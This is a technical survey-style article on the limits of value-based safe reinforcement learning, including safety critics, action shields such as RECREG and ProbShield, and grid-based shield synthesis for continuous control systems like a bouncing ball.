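# Limits of value-based safe reinforcement learning in continuous, partially observed and high-dimensional control

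## How Q-values decide which actions are safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision or a fall, after training and often during it. One family of methods, called value-based, estimates how dangerous each available action is in a given situation, rules out those whose danger exceeds a limit, and lets the agent choose among the rest. Researchers have proved that this procedure works in small problems where the agent observes everything. Robots, cars and drones rarely meet those conditions, which causes trouble for the procedure. Their positions and speeds vary continuously, their sensors detect only part of the scene, and their controls have infinitely many settings.

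### States, actions and long-run value

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. A moving car's state must therefore include its speed as well as its position, because two cars at the same spot with different speeds will move differently.

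A policy π is a rule for acting, possibly a random one, with π(a | s) the probability of choosing action a in state s. The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the optimal policy needs no further planning, because it can take the highest-valued action in every state.

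Q-values at neighbouring moments constrain one another through the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1, then leads with probability 0.8 to a state worth 10 under the policy and with probability 0.2 to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10) = 8.2. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn from the steps it takes. After each step, it moves its stored value for (s, a) a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, sets the next state's value to that of the highest-valued action there.

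### Danger as a Q-function

The same machinery can measure danger if an alarm takes the place of the reward. Let I(s) equal 1 when state s is unsafe (the car has hit something, the robot has fallen) and 0 otherwise. The safety critic Q_safe^π(s, a) is the probability that the agent, having taken action a in state s and following π from then on, ever reaches an unsafe state. Despite the name, a high value means danger. It obeys a Bellman equation of its own. If s is already unsafe, the value is 1. If not,

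Q_safe^π(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q_safe^π(s′, a′)

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network on this equation with an extra discount factor in front of the sum. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points out that the critic equals the probability of a future violation when the factor is 1 and the episode ends at the first violation. With a smaller factor, the critic understates the risk of distant violations. At a factor of 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen 29 steps from now scores 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, which is below a 5 percent limit. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the problem by counting a violation equally whenever it occurs.

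The agent has to look beyond the next state because an action can make a crash unavoidable before the crash happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres away, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If it coasts for one second, it will be 30 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time, but a check on the next state would still pass. The safety critic assigns coasting a value of 1 and braking a value of 0, although both actions lead to a state that is harmless at that moment. Control engineers call states like the one after coasting "no-win" situations, and the critic is meant to mark the actions that lead into them. Goodall and Belardinelli use the stopping-distance case, along with a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out, to motivate an assumption that their proofs need. They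 assume that if an action is too dangerous, this must become apparent within some finite number of steps.

The value 0 for braking holds only if the car keeps braking. A safety critic's estimate of danger depends on which policy acts afterwards, and researchers choose different policies. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from an early, random policy can make even a cautious action look dangerous, because reckless actions follow it. They therefore train the critic on data from a policy already constrained by the critic. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues use the combined behaviour of the agent and its safety mechanism. Goodall and Belardinelli instead assume that a backup policy trained only to stay safe takes over after the action. They argue that the approach in *Recovery RL* can rule out actions from which a good backup policy would have recovered.

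### A worked example

Given a safety critic and a risk threshold ε, the largest violation probability that an allowed action may carry, the safe action set in state s is

A_safe(s) = {a : Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε}

For example, a car approaching a traffic light can brake, ease off or hold its speed, and "unsafe" means entering the junction on red. If it brakes now, it can always stop, so the value is 0. If it eases off, there is a 10 percent chance that the light changes when the car has a 40 percent chance of failing to stop, so the Bellman equation gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If it holds its speed, there is a 30 percent chance that the light changes when the car is too close to stop, so the value is 0.30. A separate Q-function, Q_task, scores how well each action serves the journey.

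| Action | Q_safe | Q_task | Allowed at ε = 0.05? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.00 | 2 | yes |
| Ease off | 0.04 | 6 | yes |
| Hold speed | 0.30 | 9 | no |

The agent discards the actions that fail the safety test, then takes the action in A_safe(s) with the largest Q_task(s, a). Holding speed has the highest task value but fails the test. Of the remaining actions, easing off has a task value of 6 and braking has 2, so the agent eases off.

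Keeping task value and danger as two separate numbers allows a limit on danger, such as 5 percent, that means the same thing for any task. If a penalty for danger is instead subtracted from the task value, the right penalty depends on the scale of the task rewards. With a penalty of 10 per unit of probability, holding speed scores 9 − 3 = 6 and is chosen over easing off, which scores 5.6. Raising the penalty to 20 reverses the choice, because holding speed then scores 3 and easing off scores 5.2.

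A person still has to choose the threshold ε. The car would brake at ε = 0.01 but hold its speed at ε = 0.30. Srinivasan and colleagues saw a similar switch in a simulated navigation task with noisy movement, where a narrow bridge between two lava pits is the shortest way to the goal. The agent took the long way round with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2.

Sometimes no action meets the risk threshold, and the formula returns an empty set. Srinivasan and colleagues then choose the action with the lowest estimated risk, which is sensible, but that action still doesn't meet the threshold. In their robot experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot and gave up most of the remaining reward.

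### Masking, replacement and projection

Once we know the safe set, we still need a way to keep the agent in it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods for this into three types, and the car example can illustrate all three.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose the policy would brake with probability 0.2, ease off with 0.3 and hold speed with 0.5. If holding speed is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the other two to 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that acts on Q-values picks the safe action with the highest Q-value, as in the worked example.

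Replacement lets the agent propose any action and swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action just before execution. The substitute may be chosen at random from the safe set or come from a backup policy. In *Recovery RL*, a "recovery policy" trained to minimise the safety critic's value takes over whenever that value exceeds the threshold for the task policy's proposed action. A mechanism that blocks or replaces unsafe actions is called a shield, and control engineers often call a closely related mechanism a "safety filter".

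Projection also corrects an action after the agent proposes it, but replaces it with the nearest safe one. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and only accelerations up to 0.5 are safe, the car accelerates at 0.5. This requires a way to measure distance between actions, which is natural for accelerations but may not exist for a list such as "turn left, wait, sound the horn".

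With replacement and projection, the action the car carries out can differ from the one the agent proposed. If the agent learns only from executed actions, it never finds out what its rejected proposals lead to and may keep making them. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome under the proposed action, treating the shield as part of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli doubt that this is enough, and instead give every rejected action a task value of zero. Because they also assume that rewards are never negative, no rejected action can look better than an allowed one.

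### Checking each action versus budgeting the total

Much of safe reinforcement learning never computes a safe action set. It uses the constrained Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process with a cost function c(s, a) and a limit on expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

maximise V_r^π subject to V_c^π ≤ ξ

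where V_r^π is the expected return of policy π from the starting states, V_c^π is its expected total cost, and ξ is the budget. For some purposes this is the natural formulation. An example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out: no single stretch of road is unsafe, and only the total matters. Cost also has the same mathematical form as reward, so standard algorithms need little change.

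Policies with the same average number of unsafe steps can differ greatly in how likely they are to have an accident. Suppose the budget allows an average of one unsafe time step per episode. A policy with exactly one unsafe step in every episode meets this budget, and its probability of a violation during an episode is 100 percent. A policy with a hundred unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred also meets it, with a violation probability of only 1 percent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat a limit on expected cost and a limit on violation probability as distinct constraints. The two are related, as Wachi and colleagues explain, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. An undiscounted budget of 0.05 expected violations therefore guarantees a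 violation probability of at most 5 percent, though it may also forbid policies that would have met the 5 percent limit.

A policy can keep its overall crash probability within a limit and still act recklessly in rare situations. Suppose 4 percent of journeys pass an icy junction, where the policy holds its speed and crashes nine times out of ten, and that it never crashes anywhere else. Its overall crash probability is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, which is within a limit of 0.05. A per-action check at the junction would compare 0.9 with 0.05 and reject the action. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to constrained Markov decision processes because they can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. Their standard is stricter than a 5 percent threshold, because it counts an action as safe only if the agent can stay safe forever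 from every state the action could lead to.

Per-action checks can let risks add up if the critic assumes that a backup policy takes over after the current step, but the agent instead keeps taking 4 percent risks. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give each step its own risk allowance and require the allowances to sum to no more than ε. Spreading a total of 0.05 evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.0005 per step, which they concede is usually too cautious. Mestres and colleagues object that filtering actions does not in itself find the best policy under a constraint. Oh and colleagues in effect argue that it can, proving that a filter that intervenes only when necessary does not reduce long-run performance. Their proof assumes that such a filter exists, but obtaining one is the hard part for a real robot.

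### What the formula takes for granted

The expression {a : Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε} depends on three unstated assumptions. One is that the agent can look up s. Goodall and Belardinelli prove their main results for state and action sets of "manageable size", where a table can hold one number for every state-action pair. A car whose position and speed are real numbers will almost never return to exactly the same state, so a table built from its experience would have no entry for its current state.

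The agent must also know which state it is in. A camera image may show a parked van but not the child behind it, and the correct value of Q_safe depends on whether the child is there. Krasowski and colleagues assume full observability and leave partial observability to separate estimation methods.

Finally, masking requires testing the actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe masking for discrete actions as a loop that verifies each action in turn. This is easy with three actions, but a steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the loop would never finish.

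## Safe action sets when every state and action can be listed

When a task has few states and actions, a program can store a danger estimate for every state-action pair, try each pair many times and check every action before the agent takes it. The proofs for *RECREG*, a shield by Goodall and Belardinelli, illustrate what this makes possible at three levels of prior knowledge.

### Safe sets and the backup policy

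The safety rules in *RECREG* can depend on the past. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent that enters a square marked B must reach a square marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The agent's position does not show whether this countdown is running. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore pair the position with an automaton, whose current setting records how far the agent has got with the rule, and treat each combination of position and setting as a state. With 225 positions and 22 settings, the table grows from 225 states to 4,950.

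For each action, the probabilistic safe set contains the states in which the agent can take that action once, hand over to the backup policy, and keep its violation probability below the threshold. For each state, the safe action set contains the actions that meet the same condition. A better backup policy enlarges both sets because it can recover from more situations. Goodall and Belardinelli train their backup policy by Q-learning in a second table, with a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state and no discounting before then. They prove that the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest violation probability from every state, so it gives the largest possible safe sets.

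When the task policy proposes an action whose safe set does not contain the current state, the backup policy acts instead for that step only.

### Risk budgets

Theorem 1 in *RECREG*, on the total risk of a run, assumes that the backup policy, acting alone from any starting state, would violate the rule with probability below ε, and that the step allowances ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … sum to at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the shielded agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the task policy proposes. In their proof, they take the last step t at which the agent followed the task policy. The risk from then on is below ε_t, and they bound the risk of all earlier steps by the sum of the earlier allowances.

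That sum leaves out the risk of steps on which the backup policy acted. Take the earlier even split of ε = 0.05, with 0.0005 for each of 100 steps. Suppose every action in the first state leads to a crash with probability 0.04. After that, the agent can wait at no risk or hurry, with a 0.0004 probability of crashing per step. A backup policy that always waits has a total risk of 0.04, so the theorem's conditions hold. The shield gives the first step to the backup policy, because 0.04 exceeds 0.0005, and then lets the agent hurry 99 times. The probability of a crash is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9996⁹⁹, or about 0.077, which is more than 0.05. In general, the probability of a crash is at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the allowances, and this total is at most 2ε. The stated bound of 1 − ε is correct if the backup policy has no risk at the start, or if the designer sets aside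 part of ε to cover that risk.

An even split also wastes budget when the danger is concentrated in a few steps. A car that meets one difficult junction in 100 steps may take a risk of only 0.0005 there, even if the other 99 steps carry no risk. For tasks without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest allowances that shrink with the square of the step number. With ε = 0.05, the first step gets 0.03, the tenth 0.0003 and the hundredth 0.000003, so the agent can take almost no risk late in a run.

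They prefer to start with the whole budget and, after each step, subtract only the chance that the step caused a violation. Subtracting the action's entire future risk would count the same danger repeatedly, because the next step's estimate includes most of it.

### Learning the task around the blocked actions

The task policy has its own Q-table, which it updates with a modified Bellman rule:

Q(s, a) ← expected value of r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), if action a is in the safe set

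Q(s, a) ← 0, otherwise

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that each application of this rule shrinks the difference between any two Q-tables by at least the factor γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single table, and the policy that follows it earns the most reward possible without taking a blocked action. This policy is optimal for the chosen step allowances, but a different division of the same total ε might permit a better one.

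In Media Streaming, one of the paper's test tasks, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and receives a penalty of 1 whenever it chooses the fast download. This breaks the assumption that rewards are never negative, so the optimality proof does not cover the task unless someone first adds a constant to every reward. The safety argument is unaffected because it does not depend on what the task policy proposes.

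### Three levels of knowledge

In the exact mode, the designer supplies all transition probabilities. A program computes the safest backup policy and the largest safe sets before learning starts, so the shield works from the first episode.

In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting. If action a in state s has led to s′ in 30 out of 100 tries, the estimate is 0.3. The shield then calculates the probability of a violation within the next H steps, where H is long enough for any excessive danger to appear. Errors in the estimates accumulate over the H steps, but Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if every estimated distribution is within ε′/H of the true one, the calculated risk is off by at most ε′. The shield can allow for this error by comparing the calculated risk with ε_t − ε′ instead of ε_t.

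The agent needs a great deal of data to be that accurate. To reach it everywhere with probability 1 − δ, the agent must visit every state-action pair a number of times of the order of

(H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the first factor is a million, the second is 100 and the logarithm is about 9. That makes 9 × 10⁸ visits to each of 400 pairs, before constants. An agent taking 1,000 steps a second would need about 11 years.

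An error margin of 0.01 is also too large for most tasks, because ε′ must be smaller than ε_t. With the even allowance of 0.0005, the margin must be at least 20 times smaller, which requires at least 400 times as many visits.

Bounds like this are loose. The expression above simplifies a lemma in the appendix, which gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ visits for the same numbers. The lemma allows each action to lead to any of the 100 states. If each action can lead to only five, as in a gridworld where the agent sometimes slips, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10⁷. The requirement also applies to every state-action pair, including those irrelevant to safety. The data needed still scales with (H/ε′)², however, so halving the permitted error quadruples it.

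The model-free mode does not use transition probabilities. The agent learns the H-step violation probability directly, with one table for each number of remaining steps, and compares it with ε_t. This makes the check fast, but the guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every state-action pair infinitely often. The proof does not give a finite number of visits after which the shield is reliable.

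### Results in small worlds

Goodall and Belardinelli tested *RECREG* on nine tasks, with between 20 and 8,124 states before adding the automaton. They trained each method ten times and measured safety over the last 100 episodes. They report that both learning modes reached the required safety in almost all cases, but each mode's average met the target listed in their results tables in five of the nine tasks. Three of the tasks use the larger Colour Bomb gridworld, for which the tables list a target of 0.99 and the appendix lists 0.975. With the lower figure, the model-free mode meets the target in eight tasks and the model-based mode in six.

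The alternatives were less consistent than *RECREG*. Three methods based on cost budgets earned no reward in Bridge Crossing, where *RECREG* reached the goal in almost every episode. But in the smaller Colour Bomb gridworld, ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for violations was as safe as *RECREG* and earned slightly more reward.

In Mini Pacman, the largest task, the agent must collect food without meeting a ghost, and the target safety probability is 0.99. In the exact mode, which knows the transition probabilities, *RECREG* achieved 0.997 and collected the food in nearly every episode, for an average return of 0.995. The other two modes had to learn the probabilities, and both did worse. The model-based mode was almost as safe, at 0.984, but its return was 0.063, so it almost never got the food. The model-free mode had a return of 0.912, but its safety probability fell to 0.894.

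These runs took minutes to hours, far too short to meet the visit requirement. The model-based shield also estimated risks from 8,124 simulated paths per check, whereas the paper's formula requires about 80 million at the stated accuracy. The theorems therefore don't explain why the learning modes did well where they did. Simulation is slow even at this scale. Mini Pacman ran at 27 steps a second with 10,000 paths per check, compared with 2,600 when the shield only used a lookup table.

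Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method they developed with Edwin Hamel-De le Court, which also requires known probabilities. A ProbShield agent chooses an action and also how to divide its remaining risk among the states that might follow. This keeps the best policy for the total limit ε available, whereas fixed step allowances may rule it out. But the agent has many more options to learn about, and their number grows with both the number of actions and the number of successor states. If an agent could assign one of 20 risk levels to each of five successors, it would face 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations for a single action.

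| Task | Safety target | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour Bomb, larger grid | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

*RECREG* earned more reward in all four tasks, although ProbShield has the stronger optimality result. The larger set of options is a plausible reason, but the learning algorithms also differed, since ProbShield trained a neural network and *RECREG* filled in a table.

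### Rebuilding the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which states each action can lead to but not how likely each one is. They keep a range for each unknown probability, narrow it as data comes in, and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a "robust" shield uses the 30 percent figure and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the 10 percent figure and allows it.

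A robust shield blocks actions that the agent has rarely tried, which can keep the agent from ever collecting the data that might show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5 percent of training steps and pick any action at random. This helped the agent find better routes in some tasks but left those training steps unprotected.

The experiments covered five tasks with 202 to 2,000 states, with each configuration repeated 100 times and a risk limit of 5 percent. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the policy trained without a shield was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes. The robust shield reduced this to about 4 percent, but the reward fell from 30 to 8. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the limit. The shield has no memory, so it applies the same 5 percent limit at every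 step without deducting the risks already taken. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows any action within one percentage point of the safest, and in the aircraft task it relied mostly on this fallback.

In the same experiments, the shield allowed many unsafe episodes when it did not look far enough ahead. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. *RECREG* assumes that a long enough lookahead H exists, but the designer still has to find it. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but also cut the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

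### Filtering by priority

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning filters actions by Q-value without a backup policy. The designer ranks the objectives, for example safety first, then traffic rules, then speed, and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The agent learns a Q-function for each objective. It keeps the actions whose Q-values reach the safety threshold, narrows them to those that also reach the threshold for traffic rules, and takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value for speed. If none of the remaining actions reaches a threshold, it takes the one with the highest Q-value for that objective. With only safety and speed as objectives, this is the filter-then-maximise rule from the traffic-light example.

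In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) adapted the method to simulated driving. They warn that the policies it produces can be "arbitrarily bad", even when some policy meets the threshold in every state. The safety values assume that the agent will take the safest action at every later step, but it may take any action that is safe enough.

Their own version replaces the fixed threshold with a slack and accepts every action whose value is within that slack of the best. They show that the total loss cannot exceed the slack divided by 1 − γ, which is weak protection when γ is close to 1. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 1. If a collision carries a penalty of 1, the bound allows a policy that is certain to collide even when another policy would never collide.

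The method can fail in a maze of a few squares. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe such a maze, where the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad square, while a detour that avoids bad squares takes four. The original algorithm caps values at the threshold τ and then discounts them. The final move into the goal can have a value of τ, but the move before it has a value of at most γτ, and earlier moves have less. Since every action before the final move is below the threshold, the agent concentrates on the first objective and takes the direct route. Without discounting, every action has a value of τ, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

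Using a slack does not solve the problem, because a slack large enough to allow the detour also allows wasted steps. Let the goal be worth 1 and γ be 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the agent accepts the detour only if the slack is at least 0.171. One square into the detour, moving on is worth 0.81, and bumping into the wall once before moving on is worth 0.729. The difference, 0.081, is within the slack, so the agent also accepts bumping into the wall. It can do this at every step without touching a bad square, and neither objective rules it out.

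A different failure occurs when the first objective counts penalties along the way, because the agent compares only future penalties with the threshold. If the limit is 10 points and the agent has already lost 9, it still accepts a route that loses another 9. Tercan and Prabhu credit this observation to Peter Vamplew and colleagues. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues similarly ignores past risk. Fixing either problem would require the state to include the penalty or risk already accumulated, which multiplies the size of the table.

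Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly instead of filtering Q-values. It solved their version of the maze in 7 of 10 training runs when there were rewards along the path, and in 4 of 10 when the only reward was at the goal.

### Choosing the replacement action

*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2020) trains the Q-function for the task and the Q-function for each constraint separately. At every step, it finds the permitted actions by "simple enumeration", which requires a finite list of actions. An operator can change a risk limit without retraining. But the task Q-function is trained without constraints, so it may overvalue an action whose return depends on later actions that the constraints will block.

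A predictive shield can correct such values just before the agent acts. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) presents one for Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning in which the agent also learns from steps simulated with a stored model of its environment. If the agent's preferred course is not provably safe for the next N steps, the program copies the Q-values of nearby states and updates the copies by simulating further steps with the shield switched on. The agent then usually takes the action with the best updated value, after a final safety check. Jin and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks a safety constraint if it starts in a safe state and someone supplies a correct safety controller.

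Tests of the shield used gridworlds of at most 49 squares, with the learned route blocked after training. The agent hit the new obstacle when it had no shield, and stood still forever when a basic shield replaced its unsafe moves with stopping. With the predictive shield at N = 1, it found paths that were on average 6 percent longer than the shortest possible, without retraining. Each step took 1.15 seconds of computation at N = 1 and 1.76 seconds at N = 2.

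Moving obstacles would be much harder to handle. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle able to move one square per step could be on any of 25 squares after three steps. A shield that guarantees no collision would have to keep the agent off all 25, which is more than half the grid.

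## Covering a continuous state space with a grid

A table cannot hold an entry for every possible position and speed of a car. Grid methods therefore divide the state space into cells, compute a list of allowed actions for each cell, and apply that list to every state inside it. This makes the table finite but the shield more cautious, because it can allow an action in a cell only if the action is safe from every state there.

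### From cells to a shield

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) build the shield before the agent starts to train. The designer supplies a model of the system, a finite list of actions and a set of unsafe states. A program splits the range of each state variable into equal intervals, dividing the state space into rectangular cells. For each cell and action, it then works out which cells the system can reach by the next decision. A cell counts as reachable if the system can get there from at least one state in the starting cell.

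Next, the program deletes every cell that contains an unsafe state. It then deletes any remaining cell in which every action could lead to a deleted cell. Each deletion can remove the last safe action of some other cell, so the program repeats this step until it finds no more cells to delete. Suppose cell 1 contains a crash, and both actions in cell 2 can lead to cell 1. In cell 3, accelerating leads to cell 2 and braking leads to cell 4, where the car can stay parked. The program deletes cell 1, then cell 2, and then stops, because braking is still safe in cell 3. The finished shield allows only braking in cell 3.

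Control engineers call the surviving region a control-invariant set, meaning from every state in it some available control can keep the system inside forever. An agent that starts in this region and takes only allowed actions never reaches an unsafe state, regardless of what it has learned. As in the work of Oh and colleagues, every possible outcome counts, however unlikely, so the program needs no probabilities.

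Training with the shield also improves the final policy. In a cruise-control task, Brorholt and colleagues found that an agent trained with the shield had a 39 percent lower cost than one given the shield only after training, because it had learned to do well with the actions the shield allowed.

### Keeping a ball in the air

The group's running example is a bouncing ball with two state variables, height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses between 3 and 15 percent of its speed at each bounce. It is "dead" once it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. The shield must ensure that the ball never goes dead, and the agent tries to keep it alive with as few hits as possible. Training with a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball produced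 an agent that hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes, but its strategy was still unsafe.

The deletions start with the cells for a nearly motionless ball on the ground, then spread to cells where the ball is still moving but can no longer rise back to 4 metres. The remaining cells form a large region where both choices are safe and a narrow band where the agent must hit the ball.

Most of the effort goes into finding which cells an action can reach. Brorholt and colleagues tried simulating the ball from evenly spaced points in each cell. They also tried JuliaReach, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the ball could reach. The table below gives cell width in metres for height and metres per second for velocity. A width of 0.02 gives 900,000 cells, and a width of 0.01 gives 3.6 million.

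| Cell width | How the program finds reachable cells | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | Simulation from 4 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | Tests found an unsafe run |
| 0.02 | Simulation from 16 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run in a million |
| 0.01 | Simulation from 16 points per cell | 19 min | No unsafe run in a million |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | Starting state rejected as unsafe |
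| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

JuliaReach needed one calculation for every combination of cell and action. At about 20 milliseconds each, the 7.2 million calculations add up to 41 hours. The ball's motion between bounces is simple, and the same calculation is harder for most robots.

### How coarse cells create false dangers

Larger cells would require less computation, but they can make a safe system look unsafe. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a point that circles the origin at a constant distance. A round obstacle sits at the centre, so any point that starts outside the obstacle stays outside it. The state space is a square from −2 to 2 in each direction, divided into 16 cells of width 1.

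The program first deletes the four cells around the centre because they overlap the obstacle. A point at (1, 0.1), in a neighbouring cell, moves to about (0.45, −0.89) by the next time step. It stays as far from the centre as before but enters a deleted cell, so the program deletes the cell it came from as well. The same argument then applies to the next cell out, and after a few passes the program has deleted all 16 cells. The computed safe set is empty, although almost every state in the square is safe.

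Such errors grow with the number of steps. A cell records only a range, so after each step the program must treat every point in the new cell as possible, including points the real trajectory could not have reached. Over several steps, this can connect a harmless state to a crash that no real trajectory leads to. This also happened with a pole balanced on a moving cart, where a grid of 20 by 20 cells had no safe cell left, while a grid of 30 by 30 gave a usable shield. For the ball, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy existed when the cell width was 0.02 and succeeded only at 0.01.

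An empty safe set may therefore mean either that the task is impossible to do safely or that the cells are too large. The only test is to try smaller cells.

### What refinement costs

A grid that divides each of k variables into m pieces has m^k cells. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues used a grid of 520,000 cells for the ball, or about 721 intervals for each of its two variables. (They quote the 19 minutes and 41 hours alongside the figure of 520,000, but both times come from the grid of 3.6 million cells.) At the same resolution, a system with six variables would need 520,000³ cells, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Storing one byte per cell would take 140 petabytes. The 19-minute run processed about 3,200 cells a second, and at that speed the computation would take 1.4 million years. This estimate is too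 low, because four sample points per variable require 16 simulations per cell and action in two dimensions but 4,096 in six.

Six variables is a small number for a robot. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a robot arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, one for position and one for velocity. An arm with seven joints would have 14. A grid with only ten pieces per variable would then have 10¹⁴ cells, and it would still be far too coarse if the arm needed a resolution similar to the ball's.

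### When simulation replaces the proof

Sampling cut the computing time for the ball from 41 hours to 19 minutes, but it changed the kind of guarantee. JuliaReach can list cells that the ball could never reach, which makes the shield too cautious. Simulation can miss cells that the ball could reach, and then the shield may allow a fatal action, as happened with four points per cell.

More points make a missed transition less likely. For cells up to 1 unit wide, simulations with three points per variable found the right successor cell in over 99 percent of 100 million random checks. But testing the shield may not reveal the remaining errors. In a voltage converter task, two points per variable produced a shield that passed a million test runs. With three or four points, the program found that the starting state was not safe on that grid, so the two-point shield existed only because the simulations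 had missed some transitions.

A million runs without a violation still give 99 percent confidence that the chance of a violation is below about 5 in a million per run. That bound applies to the agent used in the tests, which chose at random among the allowed actions. Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent because a trained one might rarely test the shield's limits. A different agent could still spend more time in the cells where the simulations missed something, so the test provides little evidence of how safe that agent would be. The shield from JuliaReach is safe for any agent, as long as the model of the ball is correct.

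### Choosing better coordinates

The grid for the ball has to be fine because the border between safe and doomed states is a curve, and rectangles fit curves badly. The physics of the ball suggests a better way to draw the grid. A ball in flight keeps the same mechanical energy, which for each kilogram is

E = 9.81 × height + ½ × velocity²

To rise to 4 metres, the ball needs an energy of at least 9.81 × 4 = 39.2. The worst bounce leaves it with 85 percent of its speed, and so 72 percent of its energy. A falling ball that is too low to hit therefore needs at least 39.2 / 0.7225 = 54.3 to guarantee that it reaches 4 metres after the bounce. The boundary of this condition is a curve when plotted by height and velocity, but a straight line when plotted by energy, so a few large cells can follow it.

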